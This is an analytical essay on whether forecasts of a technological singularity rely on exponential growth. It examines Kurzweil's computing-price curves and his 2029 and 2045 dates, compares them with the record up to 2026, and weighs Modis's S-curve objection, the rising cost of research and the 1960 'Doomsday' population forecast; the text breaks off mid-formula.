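# Does the singularity argument depend on exponential trends?

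## The two arguments and the growth curves they use

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast that human affairs can no longer continue as before. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the word to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book.

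There are two different arguments for predicting a singularity. The trend argument, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, is that measured technological trends will continue on their present curve and produce a singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes technological change as exponential and infers that the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate. Critics answer that exponential growth eventually slows because resources run out. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, objects that Kurzweil's reasoning, taken literally, soon becomes absurd.

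Many people who expect a singularity reply that they never relied on exponential trends. They rely on the threshold argument, which holds that once AI surpasses humans at AI research, it will improve itself rapidly, whatever growth curve led to that point. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. If he was right, slower improvement in computer chips would delay the explosion but would not refute the argument.

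Writers on both sides use "exponential" loosely, often for anything that grows fast. It helps to fix the curves first.

### Five kinds of growth

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord writes each kind of growth as an equation relating a quantity's rate of increase to its current size. Let A be the quantity, dA/dt its rate of increase, and k a constant.

Linear growth follows dA/dt = k, so the quantity gains the same amount every year. Exponential growth follows dA/dt = kA, so the quantity gains the same percentage every year and its doubling time stays constant. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate keeps rising, as it does when dA/dt = kA log A.

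Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth whose equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest case is dA/dt = kA², in which doubling A also doubles its percentage growth rate. Logistic growth, the S-curve, follows dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is a ceiling. While A is far below K, the subtracted term is tiny and the curve is almost exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms nearly cancel and growth slows toward zero.

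In the table, every curve starts at 1, and each curve's k is chosen so that the curve reaches 2 after ten years. The 2 inside the logarithm is there only to keep that curve from staying at 1, since the logarithm of 1 is zero.

| Growth | Equation | Start | 10 years | 15 years | 19 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dA/dt = k | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
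| Logistic, ceiling 10 | dA/dt = kA − kA²/10 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Super-exponential | dA/dt = kA log(2A) | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = kA² | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 | infinite | none | none |

Some of these curves are hard to tell apart in early data. At year five the exponential is at 1.41 and the logistic is at 1.43, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 40 the exponential is more than twice as high as the logistic.

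The exponential never reaches infinity. It doubles every ten years, so after any finite number of decades it has doubled a finite number of times, and its value, however large, is finite. On the hyperbolic curve each doubling takes half as long as the one before: ten years, then five, then two and a half. Infinitely many such intervals add up to only twenty years, and at year 20 the equation has no finite value left to give. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and it takes a curve faster than an exponential to produce one. Economists usually work with the family dA/dt = kA^r, where Ord puts the dividing line exactly at r = 1. Any power above 1, even 1.001, yields a finite date; a power of 1 or less yields none. (Outside that family there are super-exponential curves, the one in the table among them, that never get to infinity.)

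In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students published a hyperbolic forecast in which world population became infinite on 13 November 2026. They fitted the curve to 24 population estimates covering two thousand years, assuming that a larger population cooperates more effectively and so grows faster still. According to Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), the formula outdid most demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and real population began to fall behind it only around 1993. But the growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, about when the paper came out. The demographer Dean Spears says the group misread the cause of the boom, which was falling mortality, especially among children, and mortality can fall only so far. Population therefore stayed near the curve for some thirty years after the process behind its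 growth had begun to weaken, which is a reason not to trust a growth law just because it fits the data.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. He takes the hyperbola's infinite value as a sign that the equation will stop describing the world before the date when it reaches that value. A hyperbola could still be the better model if it fitted a long period of growth more closely than an exponential did.

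Exponential growth can be slow. A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that earns 1 percent interest. The balance grows exponentially but takes about seventy years to double, which is too slow to be called a wealth explosion.

The choice of scale also matters. The same post gives the example of computer chess, where programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. If designing AI resembles chess in this respect, the post argues, smarter machines will bring only slow gains in the ability to design machines, and there will be no explosion. Ord's analysis weakens this inference because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so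 a straight line in Elo is an exponential in odds, and it is unclear which scale describes the progress better. Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line, but it doesn't remove a mathematical singularity. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date still does so on the same date.

### What people mean by "singularity"

Few people who use the word "singularity" mean an infinite value. Kurzweil writes that, mathematically, growth rates will "remain finite", and he defines the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history. Anders Sandberg's 2010 paper *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings found in the literature. They include the emergence of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), a shift to new forms of organisation, and the inflexion point of a logistic curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins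 to slow. This last definition already includes levelling off, so levelling off is hardly an objection to it. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible. He also complained that the term sounds mathematical, which leads readers to dismiss the subject as unphysical.

The most useful classification comes from Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and a party to the debate. He divides singularity thinking into three schools and identifies a core claim and a strong claim for each.

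- **Accelerating change** is Kurzweil's school. The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, from which forecasters can date the arrival of new technologies, AI included.
- **Event horizon** is Vinge's, and the name comes from the boundary of a black hole. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that predicting a smarter mind requires being at least as smart, so that nobody can foresee anything beyond that point.
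- **Intelligence explosion** is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. According to the strong claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits.

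Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well after the arrival of AI smarter than humans. The strong event horizon claim implies that the forecaster can know nothing about 2099, while the strong intelligence explosion claim implies that the forecast is much too slow, because human engineers will no longer set the pace. A smooth exponential through the whole century would therefore be evidence against an intelligence explosion, at least in Yudkowsky's strong sense. Anyone who cites Kurzweil's curves to support Good's conclusion has to say where the curves stop applying.

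Yudkowsky treats the event horizon as the original meaning of "singularity" because Vinge coined the term, but Sandberg points out that Vinge's influential 1993 essay already mixes several meanings. Chalmers uses the term in a moderate sense, to mean an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity. That sense fits the threshold argument and doesn't require the earlier trend to have a particular shape.

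### Whether, when and what follows

People who debate the singularity tend to conflate whether AI will surpass humans at AI research, when it will do so, and what will happen afterward. An argument may depend on a trend to answer one of these questions but not another.

If the threshold is five times AI's starting research ability, the hyperbolic curve in the table crosses it after 16 years, the super-exponential after about 17, the exponential after 23, the logistic after 27 and the linear after 40. A logistic curve with a ceiling of four times the starting value would never reach it. Whether AI reaches the threshold therefore depends on where any ceiling lies relative to it, and linear progress is enough if it continues for long enough.

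Sandberg calls such a case a "linear takeover". Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from far below it. Observers who struggle to distinguish levels of ability below their own see little change for a long time, then what looks like a sudden leap through the human range, although the rate of progress has not changed.

The fact that exponential growth eventually ends therefore does little to weaken the claim that AI will cross the threshold, but a ceiling near human level would weaken it a great deal. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that everyone expects growth to stop eventually, and says it will start to flatten at about the human level of knowledge, give or take an order of magnitude. This claim about AI needs its own evidence, beyond the fact that exponential growth ends.

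The predicted date does depend on the pace of growth. The same five curves, which have equal values at the start and at year ten, give crossing times from 16 to 40 years, so a forecaster who names a year has to choose a curve or use some other estimate of the pace. Chalmers doesn't have to choose because he treats time as a separate variable. He assumes that human-level AI will come "before long", which he stipulates to mean within centuries, and adds that the precise values are not too important. His argument therefore can't be used to predict what will happen in the next ten years.

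The earlier growth curve cannot show how fast progress will be after machines pass humans. AI then takes over most of the research from humans, and the pace depends on how much each gain in ability adds to the next. Progress continues at its old speed in a linear takeover, but explodes in Good's scenario. Sandberg thinks historical data on the rate of technological change probably cannot support or refute models of an intelligence explosion, because those models concern a process that has not yet begun.

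Without the trend, the argument still makes some assumptions about growth. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, defines it as the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at a rapidly accelerating rate, leading to a fundamental discontinuity in human history. Someone could accept that AI will overtake human researchers, and even accept a date for it, but still deny that acceleration will follow.

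## Kurzweil's forecast from exponential trends

Kurzweil takes his dates from a curve of the price-performance of computing, which is the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. He estimates how many calculations per second a human brain performs, finds the year in which that much computing becomes cheap, and argues that the software will be ready soon afterward. He therefore predicts human-level AI in 2029 and, by extending the same curve, a singularity in 2045.

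### The computing curve

Kurzweil calls the general principle the law of accelerating returns. In his 2001 account, it combines two feedback loops. Engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, for example by designing new computers with existing ones, and this makes progress exponential. A technology that gives better value also attracts more investment, so the growth rate itself rises. He applies the law to all technology and to biological evolution, and estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He gets his figure of twenty thousand years of progress from ten such doublings in a century.

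His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, the points curved upward instead of forming a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

Moore's law covers only the last part of this series. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors came before integrated circuits, and the curve continued through all of them. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection of his essays, describes the change from vacuum tubes to transistors. During the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. Transistors, which by then had a niche in portable radios, replaced them. In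 his account, each technology follows its own S-curve, and the successive S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to succeed it.

The claim that a new technology will always be ready to replace the old one is a generalization from four past transitions. Kurzweil supports it by arguing that investors start paying for the next technology when they see the present one maturing. That explains why people search for a replacement, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one in time.

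### The equation

Kurzweil gives the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a unit of money buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = kW, so W grows as an ordinary exponential.

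Since his data curved upward even on a logarithmic scale, he needed something faster. One way to get it is to let spending on computation grow exponentially as well. The other is to add a term to the equation:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

Dividing by W gives the percentage growth rate, 1 + ln W, which rises with the logarithm of what has already been achieved. Each thousandfold increase in W adds about 6.9 to this rate, taking it from 1 to about 7.9 when W goes from 1 to 1,000, and to about 14.8 when W reaches 1,000,000.

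The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives the exact solution for a W that starts at 1, W = exp(e^t − 1). Kurzweil's printed solution, exp(e^t), differs only by a constant factor. This growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the number of digits in W grows exponentially rather than at the steady pace of ordinary exponential growth. Like the super-exponential curve in the earlier table, W never reaches infinity.

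Kurzweil considered equations that reach infinity, including dW/dt = W², but rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with apparently finite matter and energy, and because he thought the double exponential matched the data. He justified the logarithmic term by analogy with computer networks. If the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises, but by much less than double. He assumed the value per user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so a network of n users is worth n log n in total. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n², which Kurzweil considered an overstatement. If Kurzweil had used Metcalfe's rule instead, he would have gotten a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a specific date.

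Moravec shows that squaring the factor 1 + ln W brings the infinity back, and any power above 1 does the same. No one could distinguish a power of 1 from a power of 1.1 using a series of 49 machines. The data can support faster-than-exponential growth up to 2001, but whether the equation stays finite depends on the network analogy.

Moravec's earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gives a deeper reason why past data may not predict future growth. He assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If a constant number of human researchers add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, the same assumption gives infinite speed at a finite date. Kurzweil agrees that innovations generally multiply computing power, but he assumes that they only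 add to it, which he calls a conservative assumption.

### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what every brain region does, and 10¹⁹ for one that also reproduces the important details of every neuron. At the lower figure, ten billion human brains perform 10²⁶ calculations per second.

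In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil fits a formula to the computing data, in which $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second. By this formula, the computing capacity of one human brain costs $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037, and that of the whole human race costs $1,000 in 2049. The doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045.

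Kurzweil calls cheap hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. He expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the book's argument, he observed that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year, and inferred that understanding of the brain would follow closely. He also argued that the brain's design is not very large, because the human genome, with its repetitions compressed, comes to about 23 million bytes, less than a word processor. The genome encodes a process for growing and wiring a brain, which then learns from the world, so engineers would need to recover that process and train the result.

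Kurzweil expects progress in hardware and software to produce a machine that passes the Turing test by 2029. To pass, the machine must converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He has held to that date since 1999 and has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts lays out. He expects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new hardware would then perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil does not count this as a singularity because he thinks the change is not yet profound enough. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and each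 year's new hardware to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains today.

AI Impacts objects that the argument includes no reason to set the threshold at a billion, and events of the early 2030s might already be disruptive enough to count as a singularity. Under the formula, lowering the threshold to a million would bring the date forward by only about seven years. The book's dates are also slightly inconsistent. The forecast in the main text requires $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, but the appendix puts this in 2049. For 2045, the formula gives a multiple of about 24 million.

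### How far an error moves the date

Kurzweil says that even large errors in the brain estimate shift his dates by relatively few years, which is true on an exponential curve. The table gives the year in which $1,000 buys the equivalent of one brain. It starts from the formula's value for 2005, about 50 billion calculations per second for $1,000, and assumes a constant doubling time from then on.

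| Brain's calculations per second | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2016 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2033 | 2060 |

If the brain needs 1,000 times as much computation as Kurzweil thought, the hardware needs about ten more doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That delays his forecast by ten years if the doubling time is one year, and by twenty if it is two. Under his formula, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, the delay is less than nine years.

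A longer doubling time changes the forecast more because it lengthens the whole wait. Increasing it from one year to two moves the middle row from 2023 to 2040, with the same brain estimate. Both errors together move the date to 2060. A poor brain estimate has a limited effect on the forecast only while growth stays exponential. If computing power per dollar rose by a fixed amount each year, a target 1,000 times as high would take roughly 1,000 times as long to reach.

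### The record up to 2026

Computing power per dollar kept rising after 2005, but more slowly than the formula predicted. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the earlier book came out, and he gives the current doubling time as about sixteen months. The formula implied a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, with doublings every eleven months by the end of that period.

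For 2023, the formula gave 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) checked this against Kurzweil's own later data and found it two orders of magnitude too high, which puts the true figure near 10¹⁴. Chip prices in *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, are consistent with that figure. The best value in its table, Nvidia's H100 AI chip, delivers about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second for $1,000. What counts as a calculation is debatable, and one commenter credited a cheaper gaming card with several times more, though still less than a tenth of the forecast. Counting low-precision operations is fair to Kurzweil because his 2001 projection assumed the simple kind of calculation that neural networks use.

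In 2001 Kurzweil emphasized that the logarithmic plot was not a straight line, but in 2024 he describes it as roughly straight, and in an interview with Science Friday about the new book he attributes his 2029 forecast to that straight line. A reader's review, *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), fits a line to the new chart and finds one doubling every 18.4 months over eighty years. The reviewer also notes that the fastest machines barely improved between 1978 and 1988 and took another five or six years to catch up with the trend. A doubling time of sixteen months is only slightly shorter than the eighty-year average, so the evidence since 2005 favors a plain exponential over the double exponential of Kurzweil's equation.

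The LessWrong post disputes this, arguing that estimates from recent years capture only one technology moving up an S-curve, and that a new one could return computing to the older, faster trend. The two extrapolations differ enough to test. From 2023 to 2030, the plain exponential gives about a tenfold improvement in price-performance, and the super-exponential gives about a thousandfold improvement.

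Kurzweil kept both of his headline dates. For 2029, a lower estimate of the brain's computing speed made up for a hundredfold shortfall in hardware. The reader's review points out that the new book puts the brain at 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a hundredth of the 2005 figure. With that estimate, $1,000 of computing still matched one brain in 2023. The new estimate may be more accurate. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued independently that 200 calculations per second for each connection is too high by at least a factor of ten. But the hardware forecast is hard to test if the brain estimate can be revised by as much as the hardware fell short.

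The calculation behind 2045 still fails with the same cut. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045, up from 10¹⁴ in 2023, but the original argument assumed 10²⁶. Using the lower brain estimate, spending a trillion dollars a year would then add ten thousand times the capacity of all human brains, and would not add a billion times that capacity until about 2067. Kurzweil now writes of people extending their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045 through brain-computer interfaces, a smaller multiple than before. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that the new book avoids numerical forecasts of price-performance.

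Neither 2029 nor 2045 has arrived, so Kurzweil's record can only be judged on earlier predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019. John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) reports that Kurzweil counted 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and 13 more as essentially correct, meaning that they would come true within a few years. He called three partly correct, two about ten years early and one wrong. The first two groups make up 94 percent of the predictions.

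Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, thought this scoring far too generous. Kurzweil defended his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, but a 2008 market survey projected that they would reach only about a quarter of the memory market, and 6 percent of the rest of the chip market, by 2015. Kurzweil also counted his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses as a success because some existed, arguing that he had never said they would be common.

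Volunteers from LessWrong rated Kurzweil's predictions more harshly than he did. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, they judged 172 of his claims about 2009 and found 42 percent true, 46 percent false and the rest too vague to assess. Of 105 claims about 2019, they found 24 percent true and 67 percent false. Many of the predictions that failed for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often wrong about timing. His own score covers a different list of predictions, so the results can't be compared exactly. Still, his accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, and he published his argument for a singularity in 2045 forty years in advance.

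These predictions mostly concern products and habits, so they test the link between cheaper computing and changes in daily life. That link looks weaker than the computing trend itself. The broader claim that all technical progress doubles its pace every decade has even less support. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that American productivity rose by 112 percent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019. Productivity is an imperfect measure of technology, but if the pace of progress had doubled every decade, it would have been about eleven times as high in the second period as in the first, and a fall in productivity growth would be surprising.

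### If the curve bends

If price-performance had stopped improving in 2023, the hardware part of Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 would still mostly hold. $1,000 could already buy 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which is one estimate of the brain's capacity. At the same prices, Kurzweil's highest estimate, 10¹⁹, would cost about $100 million, which a large company or a government could afford but a household could not. The first human-level AI could be that expensive, although such machines would have to become cheaper to be widespread.

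Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 would fail if computing prices stayed at their 2023 level. Adding a billion times humanity's brainpower every year would then cost at least 10²² dollars annually, far more than the world economy produces. No plausible increase in spending could make up for the missing decades of exponential growth, so this forecast depends on the trend in a way that his first does not.

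The software step in Kurzweil's argument was never based on the hardware trend, so a change in that trend neither refutes nor proves it. Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while hardware doubles every year. By 2029, productivity would double four times, a sixteenfold gain, while hardware would improve about 17 million times. He also pointed to better algorithms, which had cut the number of operations needed for one standard class of equations by a factor of 300,000 between 1945 and 1985. But these gains make a known method run faster, and in 2005 it was still an open question which method produces intelligence. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil never expressed the growth of that understanding in years or compared it with hardware growth, so his argument did not establish that the understanding and the hardware would arrive together.

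By 2024 Kurzweil had changed his account of the software, giving much of the credit to artificial neural networks with many layers, which adjust themselves by training on examples. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had described the idea to him in 1964, but it needed more computing power and data than anyone then had. Between 1969 and 2016 computing became about 2.8 billion times cheaper, and the idea began to work. This history supports a weaker link between hardware and software than the one Kurzweil proposed in 2005. Cheap computing let researchers find out which methods worked, without a complete map of the brain. But the history doesn't show how much computing the next advance will need. If the exponential trend slows before reaching that amount, progress would have to come from better methods or more money.

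One part of Kurzweil's case doesn't require further doublings in price-performance. In 2001 he argued that a machine that reaches human-level intelligence will necessarily surpass it, because machines can copy what they learn to one another in seconds and run much faster than neurons. The New Republic's *THE PROPHET*, a review of the 2024 book, reports that he also expects machine learning systems to improve themselves by designing more powerful neural networks. This argument applies whenever machines reach the threshold of human-level intelligence, so it gives no reason to expect the result in 2045 in particular.

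## The objection that exponential growth levels off

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 needs computing to keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate for decades, and critics object that nothing real grows exponentially for that long. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis argues that every exponential trend in nature is the early part of a logistic curve, and that a trend that already looks explosive has roughly eightfold growth left before it stops.

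### Modis's estimate of the remaining growth

Modis writes the logistic curve as

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the time at which growth reaches half the ceiling, and α the steepness. Long before t₀ the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the formula reduces to the pure exponential M e^(α(t − t₀)). Modis asks when the two curves become distinguishable.

Let p be the share of the ceiling that the logistic curve has reached, so that X = pM. Rearranging the formula gives e^(α(t − t₀)) = p/(1 − p), so the exponential equals M × p/(1 − p). It therefore exceeds the logistic by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the logistic's value. At p = 0.13 that fraction is 0.149, or about 15 percent. Modis thinks most readers will notice a gap this large. The ceiling at that point is 1/0.13, or about 7.7, times the present level.

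Modis uses this figure to locate what Kurzweil calls the "knee", the stage at which an exponential begins to look explosive. He argues that the knee can come no later than 13 percent of the ceiling, because after that the curve visibly stops being exponential, and not much before 10 percent, because a process that has completed less than a tenth of its growth cannot seriously affect society. He compares such a process to a tree seedling, which a rabbit can still eat. In a shorter version of the argument, *There Will Be No Singularity*, he concludes that any trend now approaching its knee will grow by another factor of 7 to 10. He raises the upper figure to 14 based on three historical cases (American oil production, Moore's law and world population).

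The algebra is right, but it gives only a minimum for the ceiling. A trend that still looks exponential has reached at most about 13 percent of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least 7.7 times the present level. It could also be a million times that level. Only the seedling rule gives a maximum, and it concerns social impact, which depends on the level a technology has reached, not on how much of its eventual growth has happened. A machine that can do a clerk's work affects clerks just as much if machines later become a thousand times better. Modis also concedes that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves when the plot's vertical scale changes.

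His cases don't settle the matter either. For Moore's law, he used Gordon Moore's expectation of three more chip generations, each doubling the number of transistors. That would multiply the number by 2³ = 8, so the present number is 12.5 percent of the ceiling. The eightfold limit is an assumption about when the doublings will end.

Computing price-performance is a better test, because Kurzweil held in 2005 that such trends were approaching their knees. By Modis's most generous figure, it should have improved at most fourteenfold after that. Yet even by the lower estimate in the previous section, $1,000 bought about 2,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. Modis could answer that the knee had not yet arrived in 2005, but then he would need another way to locate it before his rule could limit how far a trend can grow.

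### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

The same formula shows how accurate a measurement must be to reveal a ceiling. The last column of the table gives the time until the curve reaches half its ceiling, in units of its early doubling time.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Exponential exceeds logistic today by | Doubling times until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 |
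| 7.7 | 15% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0000000001% | 40 |

With measurements accurate to 5 percent, a ceiling 100 times the present level can't be distinguished from one a trillion times higher. In practice a ceiling is even harder to detect, because forecasters don't know the original exponential in advance and have to fit one to the data, which hides part of the slowdown. In Modis's oil example, an exponential fits cumulative American production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic does, although by 1951 cumulative production had reached some 20 percent of the ceiling he estimates.

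World population gives a more drastic example, also from Modis. An S-curve that he fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 levels off at no more than about ten billion people. Another, fitted to the last two thousand years, levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way. The second ceiling is more than a hundred times the first, and the stated uncertainty covers only a small part of the difference because it doesn't include uncertainty about which curve and period to use.

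S-curve forecasts can succeed when the slowdown is near. Modis fitted an S-curve to data on AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988 and projected that they would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths. Data through 1998 matched his projection. But growth was nearly over by 1994, so the slowdown had probably begun to show in the data he used.

### When one S-curve follows another

In a reply printed after Modis's chapter in the same book, Kurzweil complains that he had already made the point about S-curves himself, and that his exponential trend spans the successive S-curves of different computing technologies. He dismisses most of Modis's examples, including car accidents, AIDS and nuclear power, because they aren't information technologies. He also rejects the number of transistors on a chip as a basic measure, since it belongs to a single technology. He accepts that there is an eventual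 limit, based on the matter and energy that computation requires, but puts it trillions of times above the level at the time.

Successive S-curves can add up to an exponential, but the conditions are demanding. Each curve must multiply the previous level by a similar factor, and the curves must arrive at a steady pace. If each new technology improves computing a hundredfold before it saturates, four in a row improve it by a factor of 100 million. If each instead added the same absolute amount as the first, four would give roughly four times the first one's gain, and the long-run trend would be linear.

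Modis expects the condition to fail. He argues that a series of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, so the steps grow until the middle of the series and then shrink. He also expects lulls between steps, about as long as the periods of fast growth. The larger curve may well exist, but estimating its ceiling from early data runs into the same difficulty shown in the table, on a longer timescale. Kurzweil's four past transitions show that the condition held for about a century, but a sixth technology may not offer as large an improvement.

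### The rising cost of each advance

Progress can also slow without a fixed ceiling, because each step takes more work than the one before. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made this case against Kurzweil's timetable in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They describe a "complexity brake": as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves thought software for human-level AI would require a deep understanding of cognition, so they expected the brake to delay such software well past 2045. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their comparison of a computer, which has billions of identical transistors, with the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular task.

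Kurzweil's argument from the small size of the genome, published six years earlier, is a partial answer because it implies that much of the brain's structure comes from repeated patterns and learning. In his reply to Modis, he adds evidence that software can advance quickly. A production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Because this is a single well-defined problem, it is weak evidence of how fast anyone will discover a new kind of method.

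AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* points out that Allen and Greaves call progress slow and the singularity distant without measuring either, so nobody can tell from their argument whether 2045 is too early. They also assumed that the shortest route to the singularity ran through brain science. The neural networks behind recent AI needed far less brain science than Allen and Greaves expected, so slow progress in neuroscience did not hold AI back to the same extent.

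Economists have since measured something like the complexity brake, in chip-making among other fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity here means the growth rate per researcher. For Moore's law, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014 because the research workforce grew enough to offset a roughly eighteenfold fall in productivity. Thorstad uses the same finding against the threshold argument.

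Steady exponential growth can therefore depend on a fast-growing input. An eighteenfold rise over 43 years means that the research workforce grew by about 7 percent a year. Density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. Anyone who looked only at the density curve would have seen growth at a constant rate and no sign that it required more and more researchers.

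Suppose the workforce had stayed at its 1971 size and research had become harder only because of the density already reached. By 2014, density would have doubled about ten times instead of 21, for a total gain of about 1,100 times instead of three million. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight. Growth would have stopped being exponential at once, even without a ceiling on density. In practice, then, how long a trend like Moore's law can last depends on how long its inputs can keep growing. The number of human researchers cannot rise by 7 percent a year indefinitely, because it would double every decade and the population does not grow that fast.

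### The population forecast for 2026

Physical trends can also break even when a formula fits them well. The clearest case is the forecast in *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. The three knew the logistic curve well but rejected it for humans. In the logistic model, population growth slows as numbers rise because individuals compete for food and space, as fruit flies do in milk bottles and bacteria do in dishes. *Doomsday* argued that because humans communicate, greater numbers should speed up their growth instead.

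They fitted this assumption to their 24 estimates and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

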